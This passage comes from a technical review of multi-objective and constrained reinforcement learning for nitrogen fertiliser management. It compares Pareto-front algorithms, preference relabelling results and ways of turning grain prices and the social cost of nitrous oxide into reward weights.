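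The constraints may also have failed for other reasons. The published formulas count a violation when efficiency and surplus are *inside* their target ranges. This may be a misprint, but if the code did the same, the constraints pushed the rival agents away from the targets. The limit was also set at zero violations. Since violations can't be negative, the agents could never get below the limit, and the multiplier could never fall. The comparison shows that these constraints failed, but not how well a working constraint would do. A limit on leaching might be easier to learn because leaching builds up week by week.

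The profit agent's prices may also have been wrong. Baja and colleagues give the 2020 price as €20.49 per 100 kg of nitrogen fertiliser. A common Dutch fertiliser containing 27% nitrogen cost €22.55 per 100 kg of product in early April that year (van der Boom, 2020, *Fertilizer prices have not yet budged*) and €17.20 by late August (Bakker, 2020, *Fertilizer prices in calmer waters*). The study's figure falls between the two, so it is probably a price per 100 kg of product. A kilogram of pure nitrogen would then cost about €0.76, not €0.20.

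At the study's wheat price, an agent that paid €0.20 per kilogram of nitrogen would keep adding it until the next kilogram produced only 1.1 kg of grain. At €0.76, it would stop when the next kilogram produced 4.2 kg. If the reward used the lower price, the surplus of 120 kg is weak evidence of what a profit-maximising farmer would do.

### Soils the agent had not seen

Baja and colleagues trained the agent on one soil profile with varying amounts of initial nitrogen, then tested it in four other conditions.

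| Condition | Yield (t/ha) | Surplus (kg/ha) | Nitrogen lost (kg/ha) | Standard practice: yield | Standard practice: surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low initial nitrogen | 9.19 | 32 | 12 | 9.59 | 57 |
| High initial nitrogen | 9.40 | 29 | 73 | 9.72 | 55 |
| Fine soil (clay) | 9.88 | 25 | 0.4 | 10.04 | 46 |
| Coarse soil (sand) | 7.73 | 55 | 96 | 8.54 | 78 |

The agent's median dose was 190 kg in all four conditions, so it hardly adapted its total to the soil. On the sandy soil, it exceeded the surplus limit and produced 0.8 tonnes less grain than standard practice. The optimiser with foresight produced 8.57 tonnes there with a surplus of 40 kg and lost only 59 kg of nitrogen, so a much better result was possible. On clay, standard practice had a higher median reward than the agent, 0.93 against 0.88, although it wasn't designed for that reward.

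In the rows for initial nitrogen, the surplus was almost the same in both cases, but losses were six times as high when the soil started with more nitrogen. The surplus formula misses this difference because it leaves out nitrogen already in the soil, much of which leaches early in the season. A regulator who checked only the surplus would therefore treat the two fields alike.

### Limits on average and limits every year

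*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the standard constrained problem restricts *expected* costs. A clean year can therefore make up for a dirty one, which a yearly water standard does not allow. The paper replaces the single multiplier with a neural network that sets one for each state, so limits can apply state by state. The network tends to amplify the swings in training, and the paper's method tries to reduce them.

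*Saute RL* adds the remaining budget to the state, so the agent can become more careful as the budget runs out. In one test, a simulated car had to reach goals while avoiding hazards.

| Method | Task score | Average cost | Cost exceeded in 10% of runs | Cost exceeded in 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Standard Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

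The standard Lagrangian method left the highest-cost runs almost unchanged, while Sauté nearly eliminated costs with a slightly lower task score. These figures come from training, and the Lagrangian method barely reduced even the average cost, so they may exaggerate the difference between well-tuned versions of the two methods.

A farm has less control over whether it stays within a limit than a simulated car does. In 2020, extreme rain on the day the Dutch wheat flowered stopped the crop from taking up nitrogen, after the agent had already applied 190 kg. No method can guarantee that a farm meets its limit every year if weather after the last decision can push it over. A regulator could instead require that at most one season in ten exceeds the limit. Designers can express this as an ordinary constraint by scoring each season 1 if it exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, then requiring an expected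 score of at most 0.1. But the score comes only once a season, so it may be as hard to predict as the efficiency and surplus targets.

### When a limit works better than a weight

A limit controls the amount of pollution but leaves the loss of grain uncertain, while a weight does the reverse. A limit is therefore the better choice when harm rises sharply beyond a known level, as it may in a stream close to an algal bloom, or when the law already sets a limit. It also works better on straight stretches of the Pareto front, like those that Todman and colleagues found for British wheat, because a small change in the limit moves the best plan only slightly, whereas a small change in a weight can make it jump.

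The case for a weight is stronger for N2O, because it hardly matters which farm emits it. Suppose two farms have the same N2O limit, but the implied rate is 0.3 tonnes of grain per kilogram of N2O on one and 1.5 on the other. Shifting 0.1 kilograms of the allowance from the first to the second would add about 0.12 tonnes of grain without increasing total emissions. A uniform charge achieves such gains automatically because every farm faces the same rate. It also rewards farmers for cutting emissions that are already below the limit.

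The two can be combined in a single problem:

maximise expected (yield − λ × N2O), subject to expected leaching ≤ limit

Here someone chooses the weight on N2O in advance, and the algorithm adjusts a separate multiplier until leaching meets its limit.

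## Learning the whole Pareto front

Training with a fixed weight or limit produces one policy, which is enough if the person entitled to choose the trade-off has already done so. Learning a set of policies is worth the extra training when the weights are unknown beforehand, likely to change or disputed.

Suppose a farmer would give up 0.2 tonnes of grain to avoid a kilogram of N2O, and an environmental agency thinks the figure should be 2. Of the invented policies, the farmer prefers E (10.0 tonnes of grain and 4.0 kg of N2O) and the agency prefers B (8.0 and 1.5). If only those two policies have been trained, the two sides must choose between E and B. Learning the whole front also gives them D (9.6 and 2.6), which achieves 1.4 kg of the 2.5 kg emissions cut from E to B and gives up only 0.4 of the 2 tonnes of grain.

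The computing time may be modest. gym-DSSAT simulates a season in 0.4 seconds, so 10,000 seasons take a little over an hour, and seven training runs of that length take about eight hours, plus the time to update the networks. Adding objectives can increase this time steeply.

### Choosing the next weight

The simplest way to build a set is an *outer loop*, which trains one ordinary policy for each choice of weights. Evenly spaced weights waste many of these runs. *Optimistic Linear Support*, as *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* describes it, instead picks the weights at which a new policy could improve the current set the most:

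1. Train a policy at each extreme, with nearly all the weight on one objective.
2. Find the exchange rates at which neighbouring policies in the set tie. A missing policy would add the most at one of these rates.
3. Calculate the most that a new policy could add at each tie, and train at the rate where this figure is largest.
4. Add any new policy, find the new ties and repeat until no remaining rate could add enough to matter.

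The calculation in step 3 relies on the best attainable score being a convex function of the weights, so between two weights the algorithm has already solved, the best score can't rise above the straight line joining the two known scores. On the menu, with weights that add up to 1, the best score is 10 when all the weight is on yield (policy E) and −1 when it is all on N2O (policy A). E and A tie at an N2O weight of 0.571, where both score 2.0. The line is at 3.71 there, so a new policy could beat them by at most 1.71. Training at that weight finds D, which scores 2.63.

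| Run | Exchange rate λ (t of grain per kg of N2O) | Most a new policy could add | Best policy | New? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 0 | – | E | Yes |
| 2 | Very high | – | A | Yes |
| 3 | 1.333 | 1.71 | D | Yes |
| 4 | 2.25 | 0.45 | B | Yes |
| 5 | 0.286 | 0.24 | D and E tie | No |
| 6 | 4 | 0.18 | A and B tie | No |
| 7 | 1.455 | 0.05 | B and D tie | No |

The last three runs find no new policies, but they prove that A, B, D and E cover every exchange rate. Designers who don't mind missing a gain of 0.05 can skip run 7. The eleven evenly spaced runs tried earlier found the same four policies but didn't show that the set was complete. Neither method finds C (8.8 and 2.2), which lies in a dent in the front.

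Later versions save time by reusing old policies. With *generalised policy improvement*, the agent compares every policy's value estimates at each step and takes the action that scores highest under the new weights. If the estimates are accurate, the result is at least as good as any single policy in the set, so each new run starts with reasonable performance.

The proof of completeness assumes that every run finds the best policy for its weights. If poor training in run 4 produced A instead of B, the algorithm would rule out any worthwhile policy between A and D and would not search there again.

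### Storing sets of values

Pareto Q-learning, which Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, introduced, replaces the single number that Q-learning stores for each state and action with a set of vectors, one for each worthwhile way of continuing. In a deterministic problem the update is

Q(s, a) ← r + γ ND(all vectors in Q(s′, a′), for every action a′)

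Here ND removes the dominated vectors, and the algorithm adds the reward r to each remaining vector. Suppose an agent can fertilise this week or wait, and has already learned what it can achieve afterwards. Each vector gives tonnes of grain and kilograms of N2O, with emissions written as negative numbers.

| Action now | Reward now | Possible later returns | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertilise | (0.2, −0.2) | (1.0, −0.3) or (1.3, −0.8) | (1.2, −0.5) or (1.5, −1.0) |
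| Wait | (0, 0) | (1.0, −0.2) or (1.5, −0.7) | (1.0, −0.2) or (1.5, −0.7) |

The total (1.5, −1.0) is discarded because waiting can produce the same grain with less N2O. The update for the previous week must include all three remaining totals. One of them, (1.2, −0.5), lies in a concave part of the front, because a mixture of the two "wait" plans with the same emissions would yield 1.3 tonnes. A weighted sum would have discarded it, but Pareto Q-learning keeps it, which is why the method found nine of the ten solutions in Shah and Jeewa's Deep Sea Treasure test.

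The sets can grow very fast, especially when chance is involved. If next week may be dry or wet and the agent has three good plans for each case, it can pair any dry plan with any wet one, which gives nine combinations. Ten kinds of weather with three plans each give 59,049 combinations. Many of these are dominated, but the algorithm has to generate them before it can discard them.

Mandow, Pérez de la Cruz and Pozas (2020), in *Multi-Objective Dynamic Programming with Limited Precision*, show that the growth can be exponential even when nothing is random. In their example, an agent gains one unit of either the first or the second objective at each step. Over 26 weekly steps, there are 2²⁶, or about 67 million, possible sequences. Without discounting, only the number of times the agent picks each objective matters, so there are 27 different outcomes. With a discount factor of one half, every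 sequence has a different outcome and none dominates another, so all of them are on the front. If the agent can return to the same state indefinitely, the front may be infinite.

They round the vectors at every step so that near-duplicates merge. Rounding to 0.1 limits the example to 270 vectors per state, or 72,900 with a third objective. They report that the result approximates the true front well on their test problems. Rounding errors could matter over a growing season, though, because without discounting, an error of up to 0.05 in each of 26 weeks could add up to 1.3.

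The result is also more complicated to use than an ordinary policy. After the farmer picks a total, the agent must track which later vector it is aiming for and switch to the right one after each spell of weather. Pareto Q-learning is therefore most useful for small problems with little randomness, and a field simulated day by day is not that kind of problem.

### One network for every preference

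A *preference-conditioned* network takes the weights as an input alongside the state, so a single network can represent the whole set of policies. Training is also more efficient if what the network learns for one weighting helps it with similar ones.

Envelope Q-learning, which Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, introduced, makes this sharing explicit. The network estimates a vector Q(s, a, w) for each state, action and set of weights w. A simpler method would update the estimates for w by finding the next action that scores highest according to the estimates for the same w. Envelope Q-learning also searches over the estimates for other weights w′:

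target = r + γ Q(s′, a*, w*), where a* and w* maximise w · Q(s′, a′, w′)

Suppose the network is training at λ = 1, where the best continuation it has found leads to B, which scores 6.5. It has already learned how to reach D while training at λ = 0.3. D scores 7.0 at λ = 1, so the envelope update uses D's values immediately. With the simpler update, the network would have to learn how to reach D again.

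Yang and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to the best score for every choice of linear weights if the calculations are exact. The best outcome is hard for a neural network to fit because it jumps as the weights change. They therefore train the network to predict the full vectors first, then gradually shift the emphasis to predicting the weighted score. In the video game Super Mario Bros., with randomly chosen weights, their agent achieved about twice the average utility of the simpler method. It still targets the convex coverage set, so on the menu it could learn A, B, D and E but not C.

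How the weights enter the network matters too. Terekhov and Gulcehre (2024), in *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extended PPO to accept weights and compared three designs:

- One layer per objective processes the state, and the network blends the results in proportion to the weights.
- The network converts the state and the weights into lists of numbers of equal length and multiplies them together.
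- A second network reads the weights and generates the final layers of the first.

They experimented with the design because the adjustments that would improve each of two conflicting objectives can cancel out in shared layers. Their methods covered the front of Deep Sea Treasure well, apart from a few outliers at extreme weights, where the fuel objective had almost no weight. Designers should therefore be careful with the two ends of a learned front, which also set the ranges for a Chebyshev formula.

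The May 2026 method of Kubo and colleagues avoids the jumps because the best outcome under the smooth Chebyshev formula changes continuously with the weights. Their neural-network version still turns the slopes of the utility into temporary weights, but it trains one network for all preferences. Each update draws random preferences and some stored experience, then adjusts the policy to raise the value under the temporary weights while penalising large changes.

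On eight benchmark tasks, this method had the best average rank for hypervolume among recent methods, although the proofs do not cover neural networks. The policies are stochastic, so the method can reach mixtures of B and D that a weighted sum would miss. A farmer who needs one deterministic policy would still not get C from this method.

A network that works for many preferences may still work in only one field. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) tested leading algorithms on tasks whose conditions varied between episodes and found that the algorithms generalised poorly (*On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*). Each soil has its own Pareto front, so the best dose at a given exchange rate can differ between clay and sand. An agent that can't observe the soil type has to infer it from how the crop responds.

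### Reusing old experience with new weights

A preference-conditioned agent has to learn many behaviours from one set of experience, so researchers look for ways to use each record more than once. Suppose a week of fertilising added 0.3 tonnes of grain and 0.05 kg of N2O. The weighted reward was 0.25 at λ = 1 and would have been 0.10 at λ = 4. The exchange rate λ doesn't affect how the crop grows, so the agent can learn about both rates from the same week.

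Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2025), in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to CAPQL, the algorithm by Lu and colleagues that adds a bonus for randomness. CAPQL trains on each record only with the weights used when it was collected. Hindsight preference replay keeps the original record and adds relabelled copies. Some copies have weights drawn at random from near the original ones. Others, added at the end of an episode, have weights that match what the agent achieved, so an episode with high speed and low economy is treated as if someone had asked for speed. Copies make up between 30% and 70% of each training batch.

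They tested the method on six simulated robots, with 300,000 training steps and five random seeds. Expected utility, the average weighted return over a range of weights, rose on four robots and barely changed on the other two. It rose most on the humanoid, from 323 to 1,613. Hypervolume rose on five robots but fell by about a third on the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner.

Bonin, Strickland and Durand reached a much less favourable conclusion in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026). They tried relabelling with the achieved trade-off in 36 combinations of algorithm and task, mostly with 16 seeds each. Relabelling worsened results in 19 combinations, helped in one and made no clear difference in the other 16. The last column below gives their results for CAPQL, in standard deviations of expected utility.

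| Robot | Expected utility, CAPQL | With hindsight preference replay | Effect of relabelling in Bonin and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (two objectives) | 2,371 | 2,943 | −3.48 |
| Walker | 1,056 | 1,321 | −2.16 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,617 | 1,603 | −0.63 |
| Swimmer | 22.2 | 22.1 | −0.48 |
| Ant (two objectives) | 1,823 | 2,061 | +0.04 |
| Humanoid | 323 | 1,613 | +0.12 |

The hopper, a one-legged robot, shows most clearly how relabelling can do harm. Early in training it falls over within a few dozen steps, whatever weights it was given. Because it always produces the same brief shuffle, relabelling gives nearly all the records similar weights. The critic, which estimates future returns, then learns about that narrow range and becomes unreliable for other weights. Bonin and colleagues call this *preference coverage collapse*. In the combinations where relabelling did harm,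 the agent fell more than 10% short of the unmodified algorithm's utility for an average of 69% of possible weights.

The critic had become accurate about a few preferences at the expense of the others. Noisy labels do not explain the problem, because the critic's errors were smaller on relabelled records than on the originals in 34 of the 36 combinations.

They also found a separate fault in the standard formula for turning achieved rewards into weights, which sets negative numbers to zero. Costs are always negative, so a relabelled record puts no weight on them. A season that ended with D's 9.6 tonnes and −2.6 kg would be recorded as if only grain mattered, in which case the right choice is E. Scaling each objective to its range on the menu first would give D weights of 0.66 for yield and 0.34 for N2O. A similar correction removed the harm on the ant, and the results in the table already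 include it. Shianifar and colleagues use a smoother formula whose weights never reach exactly zero, but it would still give N2O less than 1% of the weight in this example.

The two papers conflict less than their headline results suggest. On the hopper task, Bonin and colleagues varied the share of records that they relabelled. Performance held up at 25% and 50%, dropped by half a standard deviation at 75% and collapsed only when they relabelled everything. They describe storing each relabelled record beside the original, but this pattern makes sense only if the relabelled record replaces the original. Hindsight preference replay keeps the originals, and many of its relabelled copies have weights close to the original ones, so it mostly avoids this collapse.

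The humanoid results are harder to reconcile, since Shianifar and colleagues found a fivefold gain and Bonin and colleagues found almost none. Bonin's team trained for only 150,000 steps, and the gain in the other study came late in training. But relabelling still had almost no effect when Bonin's team extended training to 400,000 steps on two slow tasks. The gain may come from the nearby weights, which Bonin's team did not test. Nobody has run both methods side by side, and the experiment with different shares covers one algorithm on one robot.

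Bonin and colleagues' own repair is to blend the two sets of weights:

weights used = 0.75 × original weights + 0.25 × achieved weights

If the original weights were 0.2 for yield and 0.8 for N2O, and the achieved weights were 0.9 and 0.1, the agent would train with blended weights of 0.375 and 0.625. This blend restored performance in 16 of the 19 harmed combinations and cut the share of neglected weights from 69% to 6%, but it made one previously unaffected combination worse. For a crop agent, the blend looks like a sensible default, provided the designers first fix the treatment of negative rewards.

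### Finding policies that no weight selects

C is the best choice for a farmer who needs one deterministic policy that yields at least 8.5 tonnes. *PA2D-MORL* partly helps to find such policies. It steers training with weights but keeps every policy that no other policy dominates, so it would keep C if training happened to produce it.

Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, search for these policies deliberately. Their method, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), repeatedly asks whether any policy beats a given point on every objective. On the menu, it would proceed as follows:

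1. Train E and A, the policies with the highest yield and the lowest emissions. Any other policy on the front must yield more than 6.0 tonnes and emit less than 4.0 kg.
2. Search for the policy that beats this corner by the widest margin, judged by its weaker objective and scaled by the ranges on the menu. C beats it by 70% of the range on yield and 60% on N2O. The smaller figure is 50% for B and 47% for D, so the search returns C.
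3. Rule out everything that C dominates and everything that would dominate C. Two regions remain, one with less than 2.2 kg of N2O and the other with more than 8.8 tonnes of grain.
4. Search both regions, which produces B and D, then search the four smaller regions that are left. They are empty, so the search ends.

Finding all five policies takes nine runs, compared with seven for the four that weights can select. The search can also stop early with a guarantee. Once it finds C, no undiscovered policy can beat every known policy by more than 1.2 units (tonnes or kilograms) on at least one objective.

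The maximum number of searches grows quickly with the number of objectives. At a precision of 0.1, the formula in *Divide and Conquer* gives a maximum of 69 searches for the menu's two objectives. A third objective with a range of 3 units would raise it to 3,201.

Röpke and colleagues compared IPRO with two methods designed for linear weights and with Pareto Conditioned Networks, which learn to choose actions that lead to a requested return. They ran IPRO with PPO, with the related algorithm A2C and with DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning. The table gives the average distance to the furthest undiscovered point on the front, so lower is better.

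| Method | Deep Sea Treasure (2 objectives) | Minecart (3) | Reacher (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| Pareto Conditioned Networks | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| Outer loop with reused policies (GPI-LS) | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

The methods for linear weights did badly on Deep Sea Treasure, whose front has concave regions, and best on Minecart, whose front was designed to have none. IPRO did reasonably well on all three environments with PPO or A2C, but it needed more training data because each search produces only one policy. Terekhov and Gulcehre note that Pareto Conditioned Networks are not suited to environments with randomness, which makes them a doubtful choice for farming.

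IPRO's guarantee also depends on how reliable its searches are. Finding a deterministic policy that beats a given point is NP-hard, so in practice IPRO searches with a neural network, which may miss a policy that exists. IPRO can correct this mistake only if a later search finds a policy in the region it had ruled out.

When designers know every transition probability and the number of states is small, they can compute the front exactly. The algorithm in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* solves one weighted problem to get a starting policy, then examines every policy that differs from it in a single state. It uses these neighbours to work out which edges and faces of the front meet at the starting policy, then moves to the policies at the other corners of those edges and faces and repeats. With 100 states and seven doses, each policy has 600 neighbours out of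 about 10⁸⁴ deterministic policies.

This shortcut works because neighbouring corners of the front almost always correspond to policies that differ in only one state. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) extends the result to cases where several policies have the same values. In an example with a sensor that transmits data, Luo and Pappas obtain the exact front without solving any decision problem.

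These exact methods recover the mixtures along each edge and face, which an outer loop leaves out. With two objectives, designers can join neighbouring policies with straight lines, but with three or more it is much harder to tell which policies to mix. None of these methods returns C. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs (Technical Report)* (2019) uses mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation technique for problems with yes-or-no choices, to find deterministic policies. This approach can take the policies on the hull from a faster method and then search only the gaps between them. A crop simulator with dozens of continuous variables is far too large for any of these calculations unless someone first simplifies it, as Gleason and colleagues did for nitrogen.

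### When a gap in the front is a training failure

All these methods can leave a gap where training went wrong, especially when one objective is harder to learn than another. In *BoreaRL*, for example, Dsouza, Ofosu and colleagues (2025) built a simulator of boreal forest, the northern woodland that stores an estimated 30% to 40% of the world's land-based carbon, much of it in permanently frozen ground. Each year for 50 years, an agent chooses how many trees to plant or remove and what share should be conifers. It receives one reward for storing carbon and another for keeping the ground frozen.

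The objectives conflict in complicated ways. Dense conifers take up a lot of carbon, and their branches catch snow, which lets cold winter air reach the soil. But their dark color makes them absorb more heat in summer. Deciduous trees reflect more sunlight when bare but let deep snow build up, which insulates the ground from the cold.

Agents trained only for carbon improved rapidly, but those trained only to prevent thaw hardly improved, even on a single site with fixed weather. Carbon provides a clear signal every year as the trees grow, while the effect on frozen ground is delayed and depends on the balance of heat over several seasons. The thaw reward also counts warming 2.5 times as heavily as cooling, since thaw is often irreversible. Two gentler versions made little difference, so the reward formula is not the main obstacle.

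Dsouza and colleagues then trained three preference-conditioned agents on randomly generated sites and compared them with fixed rules.

| Method | Average weighted reward | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| PPO that skips some sites during training | 8.5 | 84.3 |
| PPO with separate outputs for planting and not planting | 4.7 | 23.6 |
| Policy gradient with varying weights | 1.7 | 14.2 |
| Fixed rule: keep 1,000 trees per hectare | 4.3 | 20.6 |
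| Fixed rule: plant only conifers | 4.1 | 21.4 |

The ordinary PPO agent mostly pursued carbon because the steady carbon signal outweighed the noisy one from the frozen ground. The policy-gradient agent received conflicting signals as the weights varied and ended up changing very little. Both fixed rules beat it. The best agent skipped sites where it was not making progress and learned to keep mixed trees at moderate densities, which protected the ground better. Each result appears to come from a single trained agent, so luck may explain part of the differences, but the gap in hypervolume between the first two agents is large.

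The third agent found better compromises between carbon and frozen ground than the two weaker agents did in the same forests. Had Dsouza and colleagues tested only the weaker two, they could easily have concluded that few good compromises exist. Even the third agent's front may be incomplete, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from the thaw-only policies, whose caution may simply reflect a failure to learn.

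Nitrogen has a similar imbalance. In CropGym, the agent gets credit every week for the grain the crop forms, while leaching may depend on a storm weeks after the dose. If the computed front shows no way to cut leaching without losing a lot of grain, the cause could be the soil, or the agent may never have learned when to apply less. One test that needs little computation is to add a few fixed schedules to the comparison, such as the standard dose split into more applications. If any of them dominates a learned policy or falls in a gap, the computed front is wrong at that point. If none does, the gap may still be a training failure, so it is worth retraining there with new random seeds and more simulated seasons before telling a farmer that no such compromise exists.

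## Setting weights from prices and damage costs

Someone still has to choose a policy from a complete Pareto front. One way is to value grain and pollution in the same currency, using the market price of grain and economists' estimates of the harm a kilogram of pollution causes.

### From dollars to an exchange rate

The procedure has four steps:

1. State every objective in physical units, such as tonnes of grain and kilograms of N2O per hectare, and check that the damage estimate uses the same units. A cost per kilogram of N2O is too low by a factor of 1.57 if the simulator reports N2O-N.
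2. Attach a price or damage cost to one unit of each objective, using the same currency and the same year's money.
3. Divide the damage cost by the grain price to get the exchange rate λ.
4. Repeat the calculation over the plausible range of costs and prices to see whether the best policy changes.

Suppose grain sells for $200 per tonne. On the invented menu, moving from D (9.6 tonnes of grain and 2.6 kg of N2O) to E (10.0 and 4.0) adds grain worth $80 and 1.4 kg of N2O. E is therefore the better choice only if a kilogram of N2O does less than $57 of damage. This threshold is the tie at λ = 0.286, expressed in dollars. As the damage per kilogram rises, B replaces D as the best choice at $291, and A replaces B at $800.

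These thresholds leave out all other costs, which can change them considerably. If E needed 30 kg more nitrogen than D, at $1.50 per kilogram, the extra fertiliser would cost $45, leaving $35 of the extra $80. The switch from E to D would then come at $25 per kilogram of N2O instead of $57. A full reward should subtract each cost once. In CropGym, for example, Overweg and colleagues' fertiliser penalty of 10 already includes environmental harm, so adding a leaching penalty would count some of that harm twice.

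### The social cost of nitrous oxide

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines the social cost of a greenhouse gas as the monetary value of the net harm from emitting one more tonne in a given year. The EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) calculates it in four stages. The agency first projects population, income and emissions, then uses a climate model to estimate how much an extra tonne changes the temperature. It uses three damage models to convert the temperature change into losses, such as deaths from heat and lower harvests. Finally, it discounts future losses to express them in today's money.

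The discount rate has a large effect on damage estimates because much of the harm lies far in the future. At a constant rate, $100 of damage a century from now counts as $22.60 today at 1.5%, $13.80 at 2% and $8.50 at 2.5%. The EPA's rates change over time, so it labels each set of results by its near-term rate. The table gives the EPA's estimates for N2O emitted in 2026, in 2020 dollars, and applies them to the menu.

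| Near-term discount rate | Damage per kg of N2O | Exchange rate (t of grain per kg) | Best policy at $200 per tonne | Grain price above which E beats D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $40.92 | 0.205 | E | $143 |
| 2.0% | $61.49 | 0.307 | D | $215 |
| 1.5% | $96.80 | 0.484 | D | $339 |

The result at 2% is close, and a rise in the grain price from $200 to $220 would reverse it. Converting the damage costs from 2020 dollars into current ones would strengthen it. The result at 2.5% is less sensitive to inflation, since prices would have to be 40% higher than in 2020 before D became the better choice.

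The estimates also increase with the year of emission. The 2% figure passed $57 between 2022 and 2023, and the 2.5% figure will pass it between 2042 and 2043. Designers who expect to use a policy for decades should therefore also check it against the estimates for later years.

Uncertainty about the climate and uncertainty about the discount rate should be handled differently. A weighted sum can use the average of the uncertain damage, and the EPA's figures already average over many simulated futures and allow for risk aversion. The discount rate partly reflects a judgement about how much harm to future people should count, which more climate data can't settle. Reporting the best policy for each rate is better than hiding the choice of rate in a single figure.

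Someone who can't decide between the rates can also compare the losses from choosing wrongly. Choosing D instead of E loses $23 per hectare if the 2.5% estimate is right, while choosing E instead of D loses $56 per hectare if the 1.5% estimate is right. This is a reason to lean towards D.

The EPA concludes that its damage estimates are probably too low, because its models leave out most effects of changing rainfall, damage from extreme weather and the risk of passing tipping points. The models also leave out nearly all harm that emissions cause other than through climate change, which for N2O includes damage to the ozone layer.

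### Official standing in 2026

US agencies have used estimates of this kind since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The EPA published its 2023 figures to support a rule on pollution from oil and gas production. In January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14154 disbanded the working group that had recommended common values for all agencies.

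Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House's regulatory office, then told agencies that the government no longer maintained a uniform estimate. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, expects agencies to need a monetary value in few cases, if any. Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reports that the guidance revoked the earlier figure of $190 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The EPA also announced that it was revisiting the estimates. Zycher (2026), in *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*, describes the administration's October 2026 announcement that it would rescind the methane rule for oil and gas.

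Federal decisions therefore make almost no use of the 2023 estimates, although states, companies and researchers can still use them. Where a law does require a monetary value, Clark refers agencies to guidance from 2003, which sets default discount rates of 3% and 7%, and generally limits the analysis to effects within the United States. Both choices lower the damage cost. E is already the best policy at 2.5%, so it would remain the best under these rules.

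Official values have changed several times since 2017, so a policy trained on one of them may soon be out of date. This is a good reason to train a set of policies or a preference-conditioned network.

### Why the cost of leaching depends on place

The damage from nitrate, unlike that from N2O, depends on where water carries it. Microbes may turn some of the nitrate into harmless nitrogen gas on the way, and the rest may reach a well, a lake or the sea. The cost depends on how polluted that water already is, how many people use it and what they would pay to keep it clean.

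Suppose that half the nitrogen leaching from one field reaches a lake, where each kilogram does $10 of damage. The cost is then $5 per kilogram leached, which is the value of 25 kg of grain at $200 per tonne. If only a twentieth of the nitrogen leaching from a second field reaches the same lake, the cost is $0.50 per kilogram leached, or the value of 2.5 kg of grain. The costs may differ in this way even if the crop, the fertiliser and the amount leached are the same on both fields.

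The *European Nitrogen Assessment* (Sutton, Howard and colleagues, 2011) estimates that each kilogram of nitrogen lost to water does €5 to €20 of damage to aquatic ecosystems, plus up to €4 of damage to health through nitrate in drinking water. If we treat a euro as a dollar for simplicity, the ecosystem damage equals the value of 25 to 100 kg of grain.

Keeler, Gourevitch and colleagues (2016), in *The social costs of nitrogen*, traced fertiliser from fields in the US state of Minnesota to the people its pollution affected. The damage ranged from less than a tenth of a cent to more than $10 per kilogram of nitrogen. These costs are per kilogram applied and include air pollution and climate change, so they are not directly comparable with the European ones. But the range shows that a single price can mislead even within one state.

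The amount of leaching also varies between places. In the simulations by Wu and colleagues, maize fields in Iowa lost about 0.1 kg of nitrogen per hectare, while unirrigated fields in Florida lost 33 to 97 kg. At $20 per kilogram, the damage would be about $2 per hectare in Iowa and up to $1,940 in Florida. An accurate leaching weight therefore matters much more in some places than in others.

### Published weights converted into grain

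Dividing a study's weight on leaching by its weight on yield gives the amount of grain the agent would give up to prevent one kilogram of leaching. The table gives this ratio for three studies of simulated maize. The first is *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The second is *Developing and Integrating Trust Modeling into Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jang and colleagues, 2025), which also reports a survey of farmers about policies for a field in Iowa. The third is the N2O study by Zhaoan Wang and colleagues, which combined gym-DSSAT with a separate emission model.

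| Study | Weight on 1 kg of grain | Weight on 1 kg leached | Grain equivalent of 1 kg leached | Value at $200 per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | 0.2 | 5 | 25 kg | $5 |
| Wang, Jang and colleagues (Iowa) | 0.22 | 15 | 68 kg | $14 |
| Wang and colleagues (N2O) | 0.2 | 30 | 150 kg | $30 |

The largest grain equivalent is six times the smallest. The first two fall within the European range for ecosystem damage, while the third is higher than the upper estimates for ecosystems and drinking water combined. An earlier reward by Wu and colleagues gives equal weight to leaching and total above-ground plant mass. Their agent would therefore accept a kilogram of leaching for just over a kilogram of plant matter, only part of which is grain.

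None of the three studies in the table bases its leaching weight on an estimate of damage. Tao and colleagues chose a large weight to discourage leaching while keeping profits high. Wang, Jang and colleagues used the 2023 maize price of $0.22 per kilogram and set the leaching weight at ten times the price of nitrogen. If the price of nitrogen doubled, this rule would double the penalty for leaching, even though the leaching would do no more harm to a lake.

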